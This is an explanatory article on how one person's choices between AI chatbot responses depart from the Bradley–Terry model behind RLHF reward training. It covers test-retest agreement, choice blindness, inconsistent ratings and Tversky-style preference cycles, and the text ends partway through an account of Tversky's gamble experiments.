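# How individual people's choices between AI responses depart from the Bradley–Terry model

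## What the Bradley–Terry model assumes about one person's choices

Developers train many AI systems that write text, especially chatbots, partly on people's choices between responses. They show a person two responses to the same prompt and record which one the person picks. One way to train on these choices is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes its usual form in three stages. The developer first trains a language model on good example answers. Next, the developer uses many human comparisons to fit a score function, a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Finally, the developer adjusts the model to produce responses with higher scores, while a penalty keeps it close to where it started. Some newer methods skip the separate score function and train on the comparisons directly,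 but most of them keep the same assumption about how people choose.

A rater is anyone who chooses between AI responses, whether a paid annotator or an ordinary user who clicks on the better answer. A comparison is a single choice by one rater between two responses to the same prompt. A score is the number given to a response, and it is called a reward when a developer uses it to train or steer a system.

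### From choices to scores

A choice is not a number, so something has to turn the one into the other, and in this field that is nearly always the Bradley–Terry model. It is older than computers. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo, who wrote it down in 1928 to rate chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and people have since used it to rank wines, universities and scientific journals. For two responses A and B with scores sA and sB, the model gives the probability that the rater picks A as

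P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB)))

This S-shaped curve is the logistic function. When the scores are equal, the probability of picking A is 50%, and it rises towards 100% as A's lead grows, without reaching it. The log-odds of picking A (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of picking A to the probability of picking B) are exactly sA − sB, so score differences are in units of log-odds.

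Suppose responses A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0. A leads B by 1, so the odds that the rater picks A over B are exp(1), or about 2.72 to 1, which is a probability of 73%. B leads C by the same margin, so the rater also picks B over C 73% of the time. The odds of picking A over C are the product of these two odds, about 7.39 to 1, which is a probability of 88%. This prediction doesn't require observing the rater compare A with C. According to Hamilton and colleagues, the statistician I. J. Good showed in 1955 that the Bradley–Terry model follows from requiring odds to multiply in this way along every chain of items.

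Fitting runs the formula backwards. For each comparison, take the probability that the current scores give to the choice the rater actually made, take its logarithm, change the sign, and add up over all comparisons:

loss = −Σ log [ 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_chosen − s_rejected))) ]

The best scores minimize this sum. With the scores above, a rater who picks A over B adds 0.31 to the loss, and one who picks B over A adds 1.31. Picking A over C adds 0.13, and picking C over A adds 2.13. One unexpected choice of C over A offsets about seven expected choices of A, so a few odd picks between responses whose scores are far apart can change the fitted scores considerably.

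*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts using Bradley–Terry to rank AI models with using it to score individual responses. AI models, like chess players, can be compared many times. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two AI models, 130 models had shared more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model, which is plenty to estimate 130 scores. When developers fit a reward to responses, each response typically appears in only one comparison, too few to estimate a separate score for it. Developers therefore predict the score from features of the text, usually with a neural network. In the simplest version, which dates from 1973, the score is a weighted sum of features, and the fit becomes ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. The rater's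 choices then determine the weights, and responses with the same features get the same score.

### What the formula leaves out

Surveys of the field divide the model's assumptions differently. Raheja and Pochhi name two: preferences depend only on reward differences, and preferences are transitive, meaning a rater who prefers A to B and B to C will tend to prefer A to C. For a single rater, it helps to divide the assumptions further, because different habits of choice violate different parts of the formula.

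The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each response has a single score, which combines everything the rater likes or dislikes about it (accuracy, warmth, length) and stays the same in every comparison. The rater can care about several qualities at once if their weights stay fixed, since a weighted sum is still one number. The assumption fails when the weights change from pair to pair. In *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, a review of the statistics, Cattelan (2012) points out that choices can be systematically intransitive when objects have more than one aspect of interest and different aspects prevail in different comparisons. For example, a rater might compare A and B on accuracy because their tone is alike, then compare B and C on tone because neither contains an error.

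In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person chooses one response over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Scores of 2 and 1 give the higher-scored response a 73% chance of being chosen, and so do scores of 102 and 101. The scale has no zero, and as Cattelan notes, two people can make identical choices even if one likes every item and the other dislikes them all. A developer therefore cannot tell from a reward based only on comparisons that both responses were bad. The model also assumes that pairs with the same score difference are equally hard to judge. If two short answers differ in quality by the same amount as two long technical essays, the model predicts the same percentage for both pairs, even though a rater may see the gap at once between the short answers and choose almost at random between the essays.

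The assumption of a logistic curve matters less. The psychologist Louis Thurstone's model uses the normal distribution instead, and Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually give very similar fits.

The Bradley–Terry formula has no term for how the responses are laid out on the screen. If responses A and B have equal scores, the model predicts that the rater will pick A half the time, whether A is on the left or the right and whether the rater reads it first or last. Statisticians who model sport met the same problem long ago with home advantage, which they handle by adding a term to the score difference.

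The model also assumes independence from other options, meaning that the odds of choosing A over B stay the same whatever else is, or was, on offer. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce made this an axiom in 1959, and applying it to a choice between two things gives the Bradley–Terry model. Under the axiom, a person shown all three example responses together would choose A 67% of the time, B 24% and C 9%. The odds of A over B would still be 2.72 to 1, as they were without C. According to Hamilton and colleagues, Luce thought the axiom suited simple decisions, but he expected complex choices, which people make in stages, to depend on how they group the options along the way.

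The model also assumes that a score such as sA stays the same throughout a session and from one day to the next. If a rater learns something about the subject halfway through, or grows tired of long answers, their scores change, and a single fit to all their choices will return some blend of the old and new scores.

Finally, the model assumes that choices are independent of each other, so once the scores are known, one choice doesn't help predict the next. Cattelan considers this doubtful whenever the same people make many comparisons. In a survey she uses as an example, 303 students in Vienna compared six European universities, two at a time. Students who knew Italian well tended to prefer Milan, so a given student's comparisons involving Milan tended to go the same way. This violates the assumption in pooled data, where comparisons from many raters are treated as if they came from one.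 If the model is fitted to one student alone, this dependence disappears, because the student's liking for Milan is included in their own score for Milan. But one choice can still influence the next, for instance because the rater wants to appear consistent or still has a very good answer in mind.

### Where the randomness comes from

The usual account of RLHF attributes a 73% preference for one response over another to differences between raters. In the reading that Sun and colleagues spell out, every response has a true score, each rater adds a personal bias to it, and the rater always picks the response with the higher total. The 73% is the chance that the developer draws a rater who prefers the first response. If the difference between a rater's biases toward the two responses follows a logistic distribution across raters, the Bradley–Terry formula results.

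This derivation doesn't work for a single rater. A rater with fixed biases would choose the same way every time, so 73% would not describe anything that rater does. Sun and colleagues mention that the same formula can be derived by placing the randomness in the comparison itself, and a model of one person needs that version. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, write it out for each rater separately. The rater's impression of a response is its score plus a random disturbance drawn from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, and the rater picks whichever response makes the better impression. The model of one person therefore makes a psychological claim that the model of a crowd doesn't need, which is that a person's choice between the same two responses can vary, and that the gap between the scores determines exactly how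 much.

### Random variation and systematic departure

Choices are probabilistic under the model, so a rater can contradict an earlier choice without departing from it. Even a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, can occur by chance. If a rater follows the model exactly, with scores of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, and judges each pair once, the chance of that cycle is 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.12, or 6.4%. The reverse cycle is equally likely, so about one pass in eight will contain a cycle. If the three responses have equal scores, one pass in four will.

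Under the Bradley–Terry model, chance produces cycles in both directions equally often, whatever the scores. Hamilton and colleagues list this property as the product rule. If a rater, over many passes, produced cycles in one direction more often than the other, that would be one sign of a real departure from the model.

Psychologists and economists usually describe this in terms of stochastic transitivity, which is transitivity for choices that vary. Suppose the rater picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time.

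- Weak stochastic transitivity requires the rater to pick A over C at least half the time.
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires the rater to pick A over C at least as often as the larger of the other two percentages.

A moderate form, between the weak and strong forms, requires the A-over-C percentage to be at least the smaller of the other two. The Bradley–Terry model implies the strong form, and therefore the other two, but is stricter than all three. If a rater picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the model predicts that they will pick A over C 88% of the time. At 78%, strong stochastic transitivity still holds but the model does not fit. At 60%, only the weak form holds, and at 40%, none does.

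A violation of strong stochastic transitivity is the more serious finding, because changing the curve that converts score differences into probabilities cannot fix it. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) places the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models in one family, where the probability of a choice rises with the difference between two scores, and every model in the family implies strong stochastic transitivity. If a rater reliably violates it, no set of single scores can explain the choices under any such curve, whereas a rater at 78% might only need a different curve.

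Estimating one person's choice probabilities reliably takes many repeated choices. Even after a hundred repeats of the pair A and C, an estimate near 78% still has a standard error of about four percentage points. Few users will compare the same two chatbot answers a hundred times, and those who did would remember the answers, so their choices would not be independent.

### Disagreement between people and inconsistency within one

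Much of the evidence that human preferences break the model comes from pools of raters, and a pool can break it when no member does. The standard example goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in the eighteenth century. One rater ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst. Another ranks them B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Each ranking is perfectly consistent. Now count votes:

| Pair | Ranks A, B, C | Ranks B, C, A | Ranks C, A, B | Pooled result |
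|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | A | A, two to one |
| B or C | B | B | C | B, two to one |
| C or A | A | C | C | C, two to one |

The pool prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by odds of two to one. Dong and colleagues use pooled figures like these to show why no scores can fit. The log-odds that the Bradley–Terry model predicts for the three pairs must add up to zero, since (sA − sB) + (sB − sC) + (sC − sA) is zero whatever the scores. The observed log-odds are 0.69 for each pair, which add up to 2.08. The best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. A developer who looked only at the fitted scores would conclude that the raters were indifferent, when each of them has a firm ranking.

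This can also happen when raters don't always pick the response they rank higher. If each of the three follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with scores of 2, 1 and 0 for their own best, middle and worst response, they pick A over B 73%, 12% and 73% of the time, an average of 53%. By the same arithmetic, they pick B over C and C over A 53% of the time on average, so their pooled choices still form a cycle, but a weaker one.

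How common pooled cycles are depends on how people's rankings differ. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) simulated populations with random shares of the six possible rankings of three responses, and about 6% of these populations produced a cycle. They also proved that with three or more raters, whose rankings are drawn at random from a fairly general distribution, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. From this they argue that a reward cannot fully represent the preferences of a population. The argument is sound for populations, but it assumes that every individual has a strict and consistent ranking, so it isn't evidence about whether individuals do.

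A pool of choices can also fit the Bradley–Terry model when the individual raters are inconsistent. Suppose one rater prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, while another has the opposite preferences. Together they split evenly on every pair, so the model fits their pooled choices perfectly with equal scores. Pooled data can therefore make raters look more or less consistent than they are, and learning how one person chooses requires repeated or overlapping comparisons from that person.

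Even one person's choices can form a cycle when totalled over many occasions, although her ranking is consistent on each occasion. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the example of a student who repeatedly asks his adviser to choose between two of three meeting places. She teaches in a different building on each of Monday, Wednesday and Friday and always picks the nearer place, so her ranking is consistent on any one day. But over 30 offers of each pair, she picks the alumni center over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni center 20 times. These totals violate weak stochastic transitivity and make her look irrational. The paper uses the example to separate variability, where a person wants different things at different times, from structural inconsistency, where a person's preferences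 at a single moment conflict with each other.

Both cases depart from the Bradley–Terry model, since the adviser's scores change with the weekday. Recording the weekday would be enough to model the adviser well. Similarly, a model of a user who wants terse answers at work and expansive ones in the evening needs scores that depend on the occasion. But recording the occasion does not help with a person whose preferences are circular at a single moment.

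### Rewards for a single person

A personalised reward is a score function that a developer fits to one person's choices, often with help from other people's data. The simplest version, used in *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026), keeps the Bradley–Terry formula and loss, with a separate score function fitted to each user's comparisons alone.

The motive for fitting a separate reward to each person is that people disagree. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal response and another who prefers a casual one. A shared reward averages their preferences, gives both responses nearly the same score, and satisfies neither user. Separate rewards remove this conflict and also rule out disagreement between users as an explanation for a poor fit. Any misfit that remains in one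 person's data comes from that person's choices or from features that the score function can't capture.

There is usually very little data from any one person. *PerSPL* (2026), which presents a method for getting more out of that data, describes existing systems as working with "tens of pairs" per user and sorts them into three families. Some feed a description of the user into a shared reward model, some add a few adjustable parameters for each user, and some train a shared starting point that can be adapted to a person with a handful of comparisons. All three use other people's data to make up for how little each person provides.

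The model's assumptions matter more when a rater has made few comparisons, partly because the estimates are then imprecise. Suppose a rater's true score gap between two responses is 1. After the rater compares them 25 times, the estimated gap has a standard error of about 0.45, so estimates from roughly 0.1 to 1.9 would not be surprising. After five comparisons, there is a one-in-five chance that the rater has picked the higher-scoring response every time. The loss then keeps falling as the fitted gap grows, so the fitted gap is infinite unless the analyst adds a penalty, as Cattelan notes for players who win all their matches.

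So few comparisons also cannot test the model. If a rater makes twenty comparisons between forty different responses, no pair is repeated, so the data cannot show how consistently the rater chooses. No three responses are all compared with one another, so the data cannot show a cycle either. The fit still produces scores for all forty responses, but its predictions for pairs the rater never compared come entirely from the model's assumptions and other people's data.

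In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) show that when the assumptions hold, a few comparisons can be enough to estimate a user's reward with reliable margins of uncertainty. Their method treats the reward as a weighted mixture of ready-made rewards and infers the weights from the user's comparisons. In simulations, margins meant to contain the true weight 90% of the time did so 88.9% of the time after 10 comparisons and 89.2% after 25. But the simulated users chose exactly as the method assumes people choose, so the result checks the calculation without showing how inaccurate the margins would be for a real user who tends to favor the response on the left.

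In a large pool, some habits of that kind cancel out because some raters favour the left and others the right, and random placement over thousands of comparisons evens out most of what remains. With only one person, no other rater's habit offsets theirs, and random placement works badly on small samples. If a coin flip decides the sides, the longer response will appear on the same side at least 14 times in 20 comparisons for about one user in nine. For those users, a preference for one side of the screen is hard to distinguish from a preference for longer responses.

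When a personal reward is fitted to only 20 comparisons, ordinary sampling error may well be larger than the error caused by systematic departures from the Bradley–Terry model. Correcting for these departures also requires data. A term for position or length is one more number to estimate from the same 20 choices, unless it can be estimated from other people's choices.

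## How often people repeat their own choice

The Bradley–Terry model predicts how often a person will reverse a choice between the same two responses. Showing a rater the same pair again tests this prediction. Test–retest agreement is the share of these repeats in which the rater picks the same response.

How often people repeat their own choice is the baseline for measuring every other effect on choices. Suppose a rater reverses 30% of their choices when the two responses swap places on the screen. If the same rater also reverses 30% when the responses stay in place, the swap has had no visible effect.

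### Seventy-five repeated comparisons

The most direct figure for AI responses comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like a chatbot to use what it remembers about them. For the main data, 87 people supplied queries from their own ChatGPT accounts and compared two answers to each. The same model wrote both answers, one with access to personal facts about the user and one without. Participants rated each pair on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle.

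Ten participants came back three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response as before in 51 of the 75 pairs (68.0%).

| First choice | Same response preferred again | Agreement | Implied choice probability | Implied score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 71% | 0.9 |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 85% | 1.7 |
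| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 80% | 1.4 |

The sample of 75 repeats is very small. If the repeats were independent, the 95% range for overall agreement would be about 57% to 77%, but the true uncertainty is probably larger because only ten people produced them. The difference between "much" and "slightly" is in the direction the Bradley–Terry model predicts, since a larger score gap should make a choice easier to repeat. But a difference of that size would occur by chance about one time in six even if both kinds of choice were equally stable.

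An agreement rate also depends on the pairs as much as on the person, and these pairs were unusual. From 100 candidate pairs per participant, a language model picked the 15 in which the personal facts made the most difference to the answer. Two ordinary chatbot answers might be more alike, and so harder to choose between consistently. Or one of them might contain a glaring error, in which case nearly everyone would repeat their choice.

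The "about the same" option probably lowers the agreement rate. All 75 first choices favoured one response, so a repeat judgement of "about the same" counted as disagreement, even though the person might have picked the same response again if forced to choose. In the main data, 18% of judgements were ties. If the same share of repeats were ties, and a forced choice would have split them evenly between the two responses, agreement would have been about 77%.

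### From agreement to a choice probability

If a rater picks A with probability p on each occasion, they agree with themselves either by picking A twice or by picking B twice:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

With p = 0.8 this gives 0.64 + 0.04, which is the 68% in the memory study. A rater with 68% agreement therefore picks the response they like better about four times in five, which corresponds to a score difference of 1.39. A mild preference barely raises agreement because the formula is nearly flat around one half. Someone who picks A 60% of the time agrees with their own earlier choice 52% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who tosses a coin.

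The conversion assumes that the second choice doesn't depend on the first. A rater who remembers the pair and wants to seem consistent will repeat their choice more often, and so will a rater who habitually favours one side, if the responses keep their places on the screen. The conversion also assumes that p is the same on both days, which may not hold if the rater has changed, even when the screen hasn't. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesise that stress during the work could shift a rater's choices, and they write a Bradley–Terry model with different scores for each state the rater might be in. They present no new data to test this.

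The assumption most likely to be wrong is that p is the same for every pair. Agreement of 68% could also come from a rater who always makes the same choice on 36% of the pairs and chooses at random on the other 64%. This rater picks the favoured response 68% of the time on average, because random choices pick it half the time. Other mixtures with the same agreement give averages between 68% and 80%, so the formula's 80% is the highest possible average.

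This affects how to judge a model that predicts people's choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* presents a reward model that predicts 72.8% of "much better" choices, and describes this as approaching the 73.9% agreement in the table. But a stray in either of two choices can lower agreement, while a prediction is compared with only one choice. By the same arithmetic, a perfect predictor could match anywhere from 74% to 85% of these choices, so the reward model may have between about 1 and 12 points left to gain.

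### Larger studies of repeated judgements

The larger studies from 2025 and 2026 had people repeat other kinds of judgement. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analysed 404 participants who completed at least three sessions, spread over up to two weeks. Each session contained 60 pairs, and six pairs came up twice in every session, with the sides and the order of the patients' features shuffled. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, more often on pairs with harder trade-offs.

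These figures correspond directly to 1 − p. A p of 94% would give test–retest agreement of 89%, and a p of 80% would give 68%, so the least stable kidney choices look about as repeatable as the choices in the memory study. However, the measure somewhat overstates how consistent people are, because a person's usual answer is whichever one they gave more often. Someone who tossed a coin for each of six presentations would still match their usual answer 66% of the time on average.

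The kidney data also partly test the claim that the score gap determines how much a person's choices vary. Keswani and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices on the other pairs, with a weight for each of eight patient features, and used it to predict the gap for the six repeated pairs. People changed their answers more on pairs with smaller predicted gaps, as the model requires. But at the same predicted gap, people who used more of the features were less consistent, and so, to a lesser extent, were people who took longer to answer. The Bradley–Terry model predicts neither effect. However, a weighted sum of eight features is a crude estimate of how someone compares two patients, and errors in the predicted gaps could produce the same pattern.

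Some of the variation may also have been real change in how participants chose. When Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session, models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less (a correlation of −0.12). Many of the more consistent participants came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired or working out what they thought mattered. Keswani and colleagues point out that you can't tell which from the choices alone, although a developer would want to ignore changes caused by tiredness and learn from changes in what people thought mattered.

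For AI responses, the largest sample comes from *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers brought back 530 of the 1,500 people in 75 countries who had rated chatbot responses two years earlier for the PRISM dataset. Each participant talked to four AI models side by side, then ranked the four conversations and scored each one from 0 to 100. The top-scored conversation was also the top-ranked one 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. Excluding ties, the rankings and scores gave the same order for about 79% of pairs of conversations.

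This compares two formats within one sitting, so it isn't a test–retest figure, but it suggests that a good deal of inconsistency appears even without a three-day gap. The same people looked much more consistent when Kirk and colleagues showed them the descriptions of good AI behaviour that these people had written in 2023, and 92% agreed that the descriptions still reflected their preferences. That is an easier test, since people only had to endorse their own words.

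Some judgements of AI text are more repeatable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how alike two responses were on five-point scales, and later rated some pairs again with the order reversed. All the repeat ratings fell within one point of the originals. Similarity may be easier to judge than preference, but agreement within one point is also a lenient standard, since a one-point change on the memory study's scale is enough to turn "slightly better" into "about the same".

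### People who don't notice that their choice has changed

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) studied whether people remember their choices, rather than whether they repeat them, using a trick that psychologists had earlier used with photographs of faces. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After half of these choices, participants saw a single response, were told it was the one they had selected, and were asked for a reason. On four of these trials per person, it was actually the response they had rejected.

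In 91% of the 200 swapped trials (95% interval 86% to 94%), participants gave a reason without objecting, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four swaps. One participant compared two explanations of why people call Lucifer the morning star and chose the one that mentioned the planet Venus. The next screen showed the other explanation, which called Lucifer itself a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

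The 91% probably overstates how many people were unaware. The screen showed only one response, without a label marking it as A or B. A trial counted as detected only if the participant explicitly wrote that the response was not their choice. Some participants' written reasons matched the response they had really picked, which suggests they still had some memory of it. About 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, including nine who never objected during the task but described the manipulation in a later questionnaire.

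The experiment shows that people can easily lose track of which response they chose, and can fluently explain a choice they never made. So when a developer asks raters to explain their choices, a sensible explanation doesn't prove that the choice was firm.

Failing to notice the swap doesn't show that the first choice was random. People have to remember two short, unfamiliar texts to notice the swap, but they can choose between the texts while both are on the screen. Someone who would pick A 95 times out of 100 could still fail to object when B was presented as their choice a second later. Nobody compared the same pair twice, so the experiment didn't measure test–retest agreement.

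Participants had clicked on their choice before the responses were swapped, and nobody swaps responses in ordinary data collection. Wu still argues that people who notice the swap but don't object leave a corrupted label. Wu also found that participants matched the existing labels for these pairs only 56.1% of the time. Other people had supplied those labels, so this figure combines disagreement between people with inconsistency in each person's own choices.

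### Ratings that contradict each other

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, go further and argue that many of raters' answers do not express a preference at all. Their evidence comes from two sets of ratings rather than from pairwise choices. In PRISM, participants moved a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect", and the software recorded its position as a number from 1 to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100.

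A rater can score responses inconsistently and still choose between them consistently. For example, a rater who marks everything 20 points lower on Thursday than on Tuesday may still prefer the same responses on both days.

Ghafouri and colleagues first looked for pairs of very similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%). But 71 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs were not true repeats, because the prompts or the responses differed, and a rater may have good reason to score different responses differently. In a robustness check over about 44,000 PRISM pairs, the rate was 55%, so the result depends heavily on which pairs are counted.

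Ghafouri and colleagues kept only cases in which a person's ratings differed by at least 15 points. In 44 of these, the prompt, the response and the AI model were all the same. One person read the greeting "Hello" and the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" on three occasions and rated the reply 10, 50 and 100. Such cases show that large reversals happen, but not how often, because smaller differences were excluded.

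PluriHarms also reports an inconsistency ratio, which is the variation in one annotator's ratings of prompts on a single theme, such as privacy, divided by the variation in random groups of the same annotator's ratings. A ratio well below 1 means that the annotator rates prompts on the same theme alike, and a ratio near 1 means that the theme makes no difference. This too differs from test–retest agreement, because the annotator is rating different prompts rather than the same prompt twice. An annotator who carefully separates trivial privacy questions from dangerous ones will get a higher ratio than one who rates them all 90.

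Annotators below the median on this ratio gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher, on average, than those above it. This figure is the difference between the two halves' averages, although the paper's abstract presents it as the shift caused by filtering out inconsistent annotators. If the halves carry equal weight, removing one moves the overall average by half that difference, or about 6.6 points. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable raters are more permissive, but annotators who grade more finely within each theme could produce the same pattern.

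The other figure, 18.6%, is the share of prompts whose majority harm label flipped after filtering. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and recorded whether most of them rated a prompt above 50. According to their appendix, 17 prompts changed label when the panels came only from the low-ratio half instead of the full group, and 11 changed when they came only from the high-ratio half. Labels flipped whichever half was kept, as one would expect when people disagree about a prompt. This matters to a developer who relies on small panels, but it is weak evidence about whether any one person would repeat a choice.

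### No preference, a preference built on the spot, and a settled one

Ghafouri and colleagues' distinctions are more useful here than their percentages. Sometimes a rater has no preference and answers only because the task requires it. They cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions at different times were only weakly related. Sometimes a rater forms a preference on the spot from whatever comes to mind. One PRISM participant rated a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. A settled preference, by contrast, stays stable over time and under rewording, fits the person's related views and predicts what they do. Ghafouri and colleagues treat measurement errors separately, such as when a rater gives 47 to a reply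 that merely repeats the prompt.

The researchers assigned 25 of the 44 PRISM cases to "no preference", 14 to preferences built on the spot and four to measurement error, and called one a real preference that had not yet settled. They based these assignments largely on whether they could imagine someone having a preference about the content, so every greeting or thank-you went under "no preference". Some of these may have another explanation. PRISM participants often saw several responses together, so a greeting may have been rated low because a better one appeared beside it.

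Defenders of the usual approach reply that the Bradley–Terry model is a random-utility model, so it already allows for impressions that vary. If someone picks A over B on 75% of occasions, the model represents this as a weak preference, with a score difference of 1.1. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reading for preferences built on the spot and say that training on such choices can be defensible. But the 75% depends on the mix of occasions, so it may be wrong for a user who compares responses mostly at work and uses the reward mostly at home.

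They object that a random-utility model cannot separate weak preferences from two other things, one of which is having no preference at all. This seems manageable for a reward fitted to a single person. A rater who has no preference between two greetings, and picks at random, will choose each about half the time. With enough comparisons, the model gives them equal scores, which is reasonable guidance for a system that has to pick one. The problem is serious when there is only one comparison, because a random choice then counts as evidence that one greeting is better.

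The other is variation that follows something the reward shouldn't learn, such as wording or position, and it is harder to dismiss. A rater with no preference still has to choose, and may pick the response on the left or the longer one. If the responses keep their positions, a rater who picks the one on the left will repeat that choice almost every time. High test–retest agreement can therefore come from either a stable preference or a habit, and repeating the comparison unchanged doesn't show which.

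## Cycles in one person's choices

A rater can make the same choice every time a pair comes up and still produce a cycle, which no set of scores can describe. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) describes a simple habit that leads to such a cycle. The person compares two options on the attribute that matters most to them, but if the difference is small, they ignore it and decide by another attribute.

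### A rule that leads to cycles

Suppose a user compares these three answers to the same question, two at a time:

| Answer | Factual errors | Length | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 100 words | Neutral |
| B | 1 | 200 words | Warm |
| C | 0 | 210 words | Curt |

The user cares most about accuracy, then brevity, then warmth, but ignores a difference of one error or of fewer than 50 words. A has one more error than B but is much shorter, so the user picks A. B has one more error than C and their lengths differ by only ten words, so the user ignores both differences and picks B because it is warmer. But A has two more errors than C, so the user picks C over A. Bradley–Terry scores fitted to these choices give each response a 50% chance of winning any comparison, although the user's choices are completely predictable.

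The rule can be sensible when the main attribute is hard to judge. In Tversky's example, an employer cares most about intelligence but knows test scores are unreliable, so the employer treats applicants within three IQ points of each other as equally intelligent. Chatbot users often have the same problem because they can't be sure which claims in an answer are wrong.

Cycles can also arise when a person considers every attribute. Suppose a rater compares two answers one attribute at a time, turns each difference into points, and adds up the points. An answer loses 1 point if it has one more error than the other and 4 points if it has two more, and it gains 1.5 points for every 100 words it saves. Suppose three answers have 2, 1 and 0 errors and are 100, 200 and 300 words long, respectively. The shortest beats the middle one by half a point, and the middle one beats the longest by half a point.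 But the longest beats the shortest by one point, because the shortest loses 4 points for its two extra errors and gains only 3 for saving 200 words.

Tversky proved that people who choose by adding up differences on three or more attributes avoid cycles among all possible options only if, on every attribute, the points they give are proportional to the size of the difference. In that case, a rater would make the same choices by scoring each answer separately, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. He expected people to evaluate options separately when they see them one at a time, and to compare them attribute by attribute when the display is organised by attribute.

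### What chance alone produces

A single cycle is weak evidence of such a habit, because a rater who follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly also produces cycles by chance (in 12.7% of passes through the three pairs with scores of 2, 1 and 0, and in 25% with equal scores). To see why half of these run in each direction, divide the probability of one cycle by the probability of its reverse. Each pair contributes its odds, and the odds are exponentials of score differences:

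[P(A over B) × P(B over C) × P(C over A)] / [P(B over A) × P(C over B) × P(A over C)]
= exp(sA − sB) × exp(sB − sC) × exp(sC − sA)
= exp(0) = 1

Every score appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the ratio is 1 whatever the scores are. The evidence to look for is therefore an excess of cycles in one direction, but a slight excess isn't enough, because it could come from the shape of the curve. For example, if choices followed Thurstone's normal curve, and the rater picked A over B and B over C 73% of the time each, the cycles would split about 47 to 53 between the two directions.

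Stronger cycles take fewer repeats to detect. If a rater picks A over B, B over C and C over A 73% of the time each, the three log-odds add up to 3, whereas the Bradley–Terry model requires them to add up to zero. An analyst who had chosen this triple in advance would need about 13 repeats of each pair, or roughly 40 comparisons, for an 80% chance of detecting the departure at the 5% significance level. If the rater picks in the direction of the cycle only 60% of the time, the analyst would need about 66 repeats of each pair, or about 200 comparisons.

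Adding more responses and comparing each pair once is a poor substitute for repeating comparisons. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) gives the standard formula for the maximum number of cyclic triples among n responses, which is n(n² − 1)/24 when n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 when n is even. With five responses, at most 5 of the 10 triples can be cyclic. With 20 responses, the maximum is 330 of 1,140, or 29%, while a rater who tosses a coin averages 25%. The share of cyclic triples is then almost the same for the most cyclic rater possible as for one who isn't paying attention. Tversky concluded that many repeats of a few well-chosen options make a better test.

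The number of cycles can also mislead because a single choice may belong to many triples. Regenwetter and colleagues give the example of someone who ranks 102 objects consistently except for one reversed pair. The reversal creates one cycle if the two objects are two places apart in the ranking, but 100 cycles if they are at opposite ends.

### Tversky's experiments

For his main experiment, Tversky based five gambles on the rule. The first offered a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00. Each of the next four raised the chance by 1/24 and lowered the prize by 25 cents, so the last offered an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Cards showed the prize as a number but the chance only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some people to overlook the small difference in chances between neighbouring gambles and choose the larger prize, but to notice the large difference between the first and last and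 choose the better chance.

Eighteen Harvard undergraduates took part in a screening session, and Tversky kept the eight whose choices tended toward cycles. Over five weekly sessions, each student chose between every pair of gambles 20 times, with the sides randomised and other gambles mixed in to make earlier choices harder to remember. One student chose the first gamble over the second 75% of the time, the second over the third 85%, the third over the fourth 80%, and the fourth over the fifth 85%. But the same student chose the first over the fifth only 15% of the time.

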